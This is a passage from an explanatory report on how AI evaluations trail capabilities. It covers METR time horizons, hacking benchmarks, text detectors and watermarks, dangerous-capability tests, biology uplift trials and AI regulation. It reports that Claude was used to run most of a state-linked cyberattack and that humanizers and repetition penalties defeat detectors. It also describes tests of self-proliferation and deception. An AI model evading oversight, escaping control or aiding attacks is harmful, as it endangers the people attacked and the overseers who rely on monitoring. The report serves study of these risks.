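The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. But the two headline figures cover different periods and different tasks. In January 2026, changing the tasks, the testing software and some of the models was enough to lower the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The November figure also matches the earlier estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024. It is good evidence that the faster growth of the past two years has continued, but weak evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

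The faster trend surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the longest horizon was roughly 40 hours.

### A shortage of long tasks

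To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. METR's enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the other times were estimates. Adding the tasks still narrowed the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's central estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker, who said when the estimate was 14.5 hours that adding or removing one task could have changed it to eight or 20. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%,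 with a smaller effect on older models.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that paying one person to do a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000 at its minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to do it. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, the enlarged collection of tasks was "nearly saturated", meaning it could hardly distinguish between the best models.

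METR's list of updates shows the effect on its coverage. It published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 15 days after the model's release in February 2026, and one for Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after release. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't try to cover every model. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model was still the last point on the plot in October. METR added longer tasks, suited to models of that strength, in November, seven months after the announcement.

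### Disputes over the time horizon

The chart is very influential despite its wide error bars. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is good enough for a researcher who checks the output and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company whose customers receive the output directly. It estimates that unattended commercial use needs between 95% and 99.9%. METR replies that the time horizon at 80% has grown at a similar rate, so a stricter standard affects the horizon's length more than its growth rate. METR has not measured the horizon at 99%, which would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to a few faulty ones. The trend at the reliability businesses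 want is therefore an extrapolation.

The human times are uncertain too. On the longer tasks in the first study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR averages only the successes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, however, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the trend could be wrong as well.

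Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty may also have flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than the current ones.

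Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like degrees of temperature, so nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially. That seems right, but it matters less for some uses of the chart. A manager who wants to know whether an agent can take over a day's work needs the horizon in hours, and doesn't need each doubling to be an equal gain in intelligence.

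The trend also appears outside METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, though a language model estimated how long the problems would take humans.

The differences between METR's tests and ordinary work are harder to account for. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who did them to establish how long they take had never seen the code before. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. A one-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only a few minutes of an experienced employee's time. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those that were unfamiliar or in which the situation changed as the model worked, but their performance on these had been improving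 at a similar pace to their performance on tidier ones.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. Projecting METR's trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures are about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the estimates to the specific models the companies used.

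Those ratios compare the companies' figures with projections, since METR had no measurements that high. The projections are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam accepts may not be ideal for this purpose. If the companies measured tasks by their own employees' speed, that could explain another part of the gap. Even a factor of 18 would not close it completely, so the evidence favours Naam's practical point that the horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates how long a job an AI system can take over in a real research group.

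For its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The popularity of AI tools has made it harder to measure in experiments how much they speed up programmers' work. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Its follow-up suggests that newer tools speed them up considerably, but METR now calls the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

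### Hacking tests and real attacks

By July 2026 the makers of hacking tests had the same shortage of hard tasks as METR. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has a reason to describe its agents as strong, but Anthropic's results on Cybench also suggest saturation.

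The replacement tests simulate a whole attack on a realistic network instead of posing a single puzzle. Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released one in late June 2026, and the companies Wiz and Vals AI were developing others. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a standard way to rate jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) by how much harm they allow. Slater wanted future tests to also record the cost and effort of an attack. He still thought testers were "very far away" from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

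The US government gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do. In early July, Axios cited a Financial Times report that the standards might arrive within days, but that report doesn't show whether the agencies met the deadline. One drawback of a classified process is that companies that want to protect their networks can't consult the results.

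Misuse began before any of these tests existed. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the security company Check Point described forum posts in which criminals showed off simple malicious programs they had made with ChatGPT. CyberSecEval was released 11 months later. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to four governments had used language models, mostly for research, translation and routine programming.

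Tests of AI's hacking ability came before attacks that AI carried out largely by itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, and estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Cybench, one such test, was 15 months old by then, but models were already close to the maximum score.

Official warnings about a broader rise came a year after that disclosure. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure that had been under way since at least October, Newsweek reported. The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.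 A benchmark that records only whether a model can solve a hard exercise wouldn't show that change, which is a reason to measure cost, as Slater proposed.

### The lags

The first table measures the lag for each kind of test from two dates for public coding assistants, Copilot's preview in June 2021 and its general release in June 2022. Lags are differences between calendar months, except that HumanEval's eight-day lag counts as zero. If InterCode-CTF were counted as the first hacking exercise, the lag for that kind of test would be at least eight months shorter.

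| Kind of test | First example used here | Months from preview | Months from general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | HumanEval (July 2021) | 0 | −11 |
| Insecure suggestions | Pearce and colleagues (August 2021) | 2 | −10 |
| Repairs to real software | SWE-bench (October 2023) | 28 | 16 |
| Willingness to help with attacks | CyberSecEval (December 2023) | 30 | 18 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Cybench (August 2024) | 38 | 26 |
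| Time horizon | METR (March 2025) | 45 | 33 |

The second table starts from the ability or model each test was meant to measure. The last row assumes the US agencies met their deadline.

| Capability date | Response | Kind of lag | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, first demonstration (July 2021) | HumanEval (July 2021) | Nominal | 0 |
| Devin, first demonstration (March 2024) | SWE-bench (October 2023) | Nominal | −5 |
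| Devin, first demonstration (March 2024) | Cognition's SWE-bench score (March 2024) | Effective | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, public access (November 2025) | METR's estimate (February 2026) | Effective | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, public access (February 2026) | METR's estimate (February 2026) | Effective | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first demonstration (April 2026) | METR's longer tasks (November 2026) | Effective | 7 |
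| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | CyberSecEval (December 2023) | Nominal | 13 |
| Attacks run largely by AI, first disclosure (November 2025) | Cybench (August 2024) | Nominal | −15 |
| Attacks run largely by AI, first disclosure (November 2025) | US classified testing process due (August 2026) | Policy | 9 |

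## Language models: machine-written text and dangerous abilities

Evaluators can test code by running it, but they have no equally direct way to tell who wrote an essay or whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Detectors for machine-written text appeared within months of the first fluent language models. They are now very accurate on unaltered text, but rewriting tools can still defeat them. By the time the best-known tests of dangerous biological knowledge appeared, leading models could already do well on them.

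### GPT-2 and the first detectors

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released the model in stages. The smallest of four sizes came out in February, the next two in May and August, and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

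In May OpenAI also published samples from all four model sizes, along with a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words occur. When half the text was human and half was machine-written, the detector was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Accuracy for the largest rose to 93% when the model had picked each word from its 40 most likely options, which makes its text less varied. The November release included a stronger detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text.

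*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers and colleagues, 2019), also from May, introduced Grover, a model that both writes fake news articles and detects them. The best earlier detectors reached 73% accuracy on its articles, and the largest Grover reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best generators of fake news are also the best detectors. OpenAI, by contrast, found that its strongest detector was a further-trained version of RoBERTa, a model for reading text, which did better than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

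The nominal lag is three months, from GPT-2's first demonstration in February to OpenAI's detector in May. Measured from the full model's public release in November, coverage came six months early, because the May samples included that model's text. Researchers had tried to recognise machine text earlier, but the clues changed as models improved. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) cites a 2008 study whose main clue pointed in the opposite direction from its own.

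### How word probabilities give a text away

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing, usually from among the likelier ones. A detector can run a similar model over a finished text and record how probable each word was. A common summary is the perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each *p* is the probability of one word given the words before it. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. With two odder choices, at 0.5, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.04, it is 10. Machine text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text.

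GLTR colours each word in a text by its rank among a language model's predictions, with green for the 10 most likely words, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000, and purple for all others. Gehrmann and colleagues found that human text used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated text did. In a test, 35 students picked out real texts with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

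Perplexity alone is a poor test for machine text, because a strange prompt can make a model's output surprising. Binoculars (2024) therefore divides a passage's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for that passage are to another model. DetectGPT (2023) makes small changes to a text and checks whether it becomes less probable, as machine text usually does. Rewriting weakens both methods. *Humanized but Still True* (2026) cites a comparison in which Binoculars and a faster version of DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

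### ChatGPT and the withdrawn classifier

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It was free, so public access and cheap use began on the same day. Detectors for machine-written text had existed for 42 months, but they were trained on the output of much weaker models. A student, Edward Tian, released GPTZero in January 2023, and OpenAI published a new classifier on 31 January, so detection effectively lagged ChatGPT by two months.

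OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a teacher had 100 essays and AI wrote 20 of them, the classifier would, at those rates, catch about five of the 20 and wrongly flag about seven of the 80 that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July that year because of its low accuracy.

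Other detectors did badly too. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* quotes a 2023 study of 14 detectors that called them "neither accurate nor reliable". *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, according to Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, while the same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

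The likely cause is that people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictable sentences, which have low perplexity. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, false alarms fell sharply, so the detectors were more likely to classify an essay as human-written after AI had edited it.

### RAID

By 2024 many companies were claiming that their detectors of machine-written text were at least 99% accurate, usually based on their own test sets. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) built a shared benchmark of more than six million news articles, recipes, poems, reviews and other texts from 11 models. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, then measured how much machine text the detector caught. One detector, ZeroGPT, flagged at least 16.9% of human texts at every threshold.

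Like speech and image detectors, text detectors often missed output from unfamiliar generators. A detector OpenAI trained on GPT-2's text caught 96% of GPT-2's output but only 34% of GPT-4's. GPTZero caught 97% of GPT-4's output but only 39% of GPT-2's.

Changing a model's settings was sometimes enough to hide its text from detectors. Some developers let users apply a repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words. Dugan and colleagues found that this reduced detection by up to 38 percentage points, and that earlier benchmarks had not tested it. Their benchmark, RAID, came out 14 months after GPT-4's public release, though smaller tests may have included GPT-4 sooner.

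### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them in August 2025 on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4, which had been public for three months. Pangram, the best detector, wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages in any category of writing and missed at most 2% of AI passages. An open detector trained on GPT-2's text flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages.

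These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and category after seeing the answers. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Pangram still did well when they set a strict limit on false alarms.

Epoch AI instead used the detectors' own labels, from their June 2026 versions. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human-written passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly all the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when a model first read five passages by an author and then imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its texts. Scientific writing was the hardest to classify, and Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's imitations of it.

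Those human passages all predate ChatGPT. Today people often have AI polish their own drafts, which makes it unclear what counts as a detection error. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of 642 research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts when unedited.

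Karr and colleagues describe the flags as a risk to honest writers. That is fair if a university allows AI editing, but the model had rewritten the wording, so the detectors were arguably right about who wrote the prose. The more serious failure was that both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions after Karr and colleagues ran them through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so a detector's success against one humanizer is weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

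Institutions are using the detectors anyway. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that the detector Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 papers submitted to one of its tracks in 2026. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) consider commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

The latest results partly bear out the old claim about Grover. In December 2026 Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reported that ordinary chatbots can now detect AI text as well as specialised detectors can. They gave each model one text and a fixed set of instructions, with no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

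On a smaller sample, accuracy at telling machine-written prose from human prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, closely tracking models' general ability. If that continues, as models get better at writing they will usually get better at detection too, which hasn't happened with voices or images. Humanizers remain a problem, and the newest text may be harder to detect. Gemini flagged as machine-written 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram had judged human, and nobody can be sure who wrote those.

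### Watermarks in text

A watermark for text is a pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple method in January 2023. Before each word, the program uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If *G* of *T* words are green, the score is

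z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

A person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. If 140 are green, z is about 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts.

The watermarking method relies on the model having a real choice of words, so it works poorly on short answers and on facts that can be worded only one way. Heavy paraphrasing removes the watermark, and users of open models can switch it off, as they can with image watermarks. Google uses its own version, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. In 2024 it reported a trial on about 20 million responses in which users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. OpenAI also built a text watermark, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had held it back for about a year, partly for fear of losing users.

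### Testing GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Before the release, it had outside experts look for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the experts put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were vague, impractical or wrong, especially when the experts wanted instructions with several steps, and they could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

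The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, studied whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found the model "ineffective" at this. OpenAI cautioned that the center had tested early versions without extra training for the task, and that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model. The test existed before GPT-4 could pass it, but an early version's failure is weak evidence about the version that millions of people later used. The weapons questions had no pass mark, so they can't show when a model became dangerous.

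Two months after the release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out what such testing should cover. The researchers recommend testing both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. They list nine dangerous abilities, including deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model escaping its developer's control and spreading). They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when used by someone who wanted to. Very few existing tests, they found, were aimed at harm on that scale.

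In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation, and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities. The tests came before the models could pass most of them, and breaking long tasks into steps let the testers see partial progress. One self-proliferation task was to set up a language model on a new server. A model that can do this has one of the skills it would need to spread, but it would still have to pay for the server and avoid being noticed.

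### Biology tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in the same month. It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). One of its purposes is to test whether developers have removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

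In the original WMDP study, GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The model had been public for a year by then, so the benchmark came too late to warn of that level of knowledge. High scores are also not direct evidence of danger, because the questions test only knowledge related to weapons, and the published version leaves out the most sensitive material.

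The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions are about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked right only if it identifies all the correct ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

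On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts. The nominal lag between o3's release and the test is zero months, but the true lag is longer if an earlier model could already have beaten the average expert. The VCT therefore gave no advance warning that models would overtake virologists on such questions.

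A high VCT score shows that a model can give good written advice about a described problem. It does not show whether an untrained person could use the advice, which researchers have tried to find out by experiment.

### Experiments with novices

Two of the first public experiments appeared in January 2024. RAND found no significant difference between written biological attack plans from teams with a language model and those from teams with only the internet. In OpenAI's study of 100 people, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for biology experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

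By 2025 the gains on such tasks were large. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The assisted novices also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study was small, with ten people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming tasks.

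The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently missed some of the help available, so studying today's novices may underestimate what more practised users could do.

Laboratory work produced a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them students with little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. Their main goal was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy, without being taught how. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

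Four of the 77 people with AI finished these three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before stopping. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

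The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The results are fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about small groups with some training or about later models.

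Both studies appeared in February 2026, ten months after o3's release. A company can test a new model on a question set such as VCT in a day. Trials like this come closest to measuring real danger, but they take months to run and analyse, so their results are the most out of date.

### Laws on general-purpose and frontier models

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by use. It set strict duties for purposes such as hiring, but none specifically for general-purpose models. Member states first mentioned such systems in a compromise text that November, mainly to say that the law did not automatically cover them. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed on a version that would later apply some duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed direct duties for the developers of the underlying models.

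These duties nearly disappeared again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. In December negotiators reached a compromise with two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Developers whose models could pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

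The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's lag depends on which date is used, since the Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release but gained these enforcement powers 45 months after it.

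China moved faster, proposing rules for public generative AI services in April 2023 that took effect that August, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The rules deal mostly with content, training data and security reviews, and don't set out the kind of tests for dangerous abilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed.

In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT was released. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so they can be adopted and revoked quickly. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

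States then acted on their own. California's governor vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

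The EU and both states largely leave the choice of tests to developers, codes of practice or later standards. Legislators therefore didn't have to wait for better tests, but a developer can comply by using a weak test if nobody has built a stronger one.

### The lags

The table's lags for RAID and for Jabarian and Imas are upper limits, because a smaller test may have covered the same models sooner. All the policy lags start from ChatGPT's public release, since most of these rules respond to general-purpose models as a group.

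| Capability date | Response | Kind of lag | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first demonstration (February 2019) | OpenAI's first detector (May 2019) | Nominal | 3 |
| Full GPT-2, public access (November 2019) | OpenAI's first detector (May 2019) | Effective | −6 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | OpenAI's first detector (May 2019) | Nominal | −42 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | OpenAI's new classifier (January 2023) | Effective | 2 |
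| GPT-4, public access (March 2023) | Dugan and colleagues (May 2024) | Effective | at most 14 |
| Claude Opus 4, public access (May 2025) | Jabarian and Imas (August 2025) | Effective | at most 3 |
| GPT-4, public access (March 2023) | Results of outside testing (March 2023) | Effective | 0 |
| GPT-4, public access (March 2023) | OpenAI's study of 100 people (January 2024) | Effective | 10 |
| GPT-4, public access (March 2023) | WMDP (March 2024) | Nominal | 12 |
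| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, public access (February 2024) | Google DeepMind's tests (March 2024) | Effective | 1 |
| o3, public access (April 2025) | VCT (April 2025) | Nominal | 0 |
| o3, public access (April 2025) | Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) | Effective | 10 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | EU AI Act proposed (April 2021) | Policy | −19 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | EU AI Act adopted (May 2024) | Policy | 18 |
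| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | EU duties for general-purpose models take effect (August 2025) | Policy | 33 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | EU enforcement powers take effect (August 2026) | Policy | 45 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | China's generative AI rules take effect (August 2023) | Policy | 9 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | US executive order adopted (October 2023; revoked January 2025) | Policy | 11 |
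| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | California's SB 53 adopted (September 2025) | Policy | 34 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | California's SB 53 takes effect (January 2026) | Policy | 38 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | New York's RAISE Act adopted (December 2025) | Policy | 37 |
| ChatGPT, public access (November 2022) | New York's RAISE Act due to take effect (January 2027) | Policy | 50 |

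## How long a benchmark stays useful

The lags described so far are the time between a new ability and the first test of it. A second lag can follow if models outgrow a test before a harder one is ready. In 2026, for example, METR's longer software tasks arrived seven months after Anthropic announced a model that the old tasks could not measure. General tests of language and knowledge have a longer history of replacement, and their harder successors have usually arrived in time.

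### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

GLUE came out in April 2018 with nine reading tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best model its makers tried averaged about 70 out of 100. Models passed the human average of 87.1 in June 2019. SuperGLUE had come out a month earlier with eight harder tasks, including Word in Context, on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Models passed SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 in January 2021.

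"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" introduced the MMLU benchmark in September 2020. MMLU tests knowledge rather than reading, with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%, which Google's Gemini Ultra reached in December 2023.

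GPQA, from November 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions that skilled people from other fields mostly get wrong, even with web access. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, a stricter selection of the questions. OpenAI's o3 beat the experts' score of 81.2% when the company first demonstrated it in December 2024. By spring 2026 the top score was 93%, according to the blog Virtual Uncle.

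*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the next test on 23 January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for it and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. They published 3,000, then removed some and replaced only some of those, leaving 2,500. OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and by early 2026 the best models scored around 50%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*.

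| Benchmark | Released | First top score | Later top score | Months until a model matched the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | about 91 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | about 91 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | over 90% | 39 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 93% | 13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | about 50% | no comparable human score |

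The last column uses human scores because the dates when models passed them are fairly clear, but a test can remain useful after that. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. If he is right, GPQA still separated the best models for about a year after o3 beat the experts.

SuperGLUE, MMLU and GPQA each appeared between one and four months before models matched the human score on the previous test. Humanity's Last Exam appeared a month after o3 passed the experts on GPQA, but most of a year before Burnham's date for GPQA's saturation. These are the well-known cases in which someone built a harder test, so they don't show how often nobody did. The replacements also changed what researchers were measuring, from skills such as reading comprehension to specialist knowledge.

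In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, which isn't comparable with scores on the original exam because the questions differ. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The two best models both scored 78% on reasoning but only 58% and 50% on knowledge. Models still fall well short of a perfect score mainly because they don't know enough obscure facts.

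### Why benchmarks wear out

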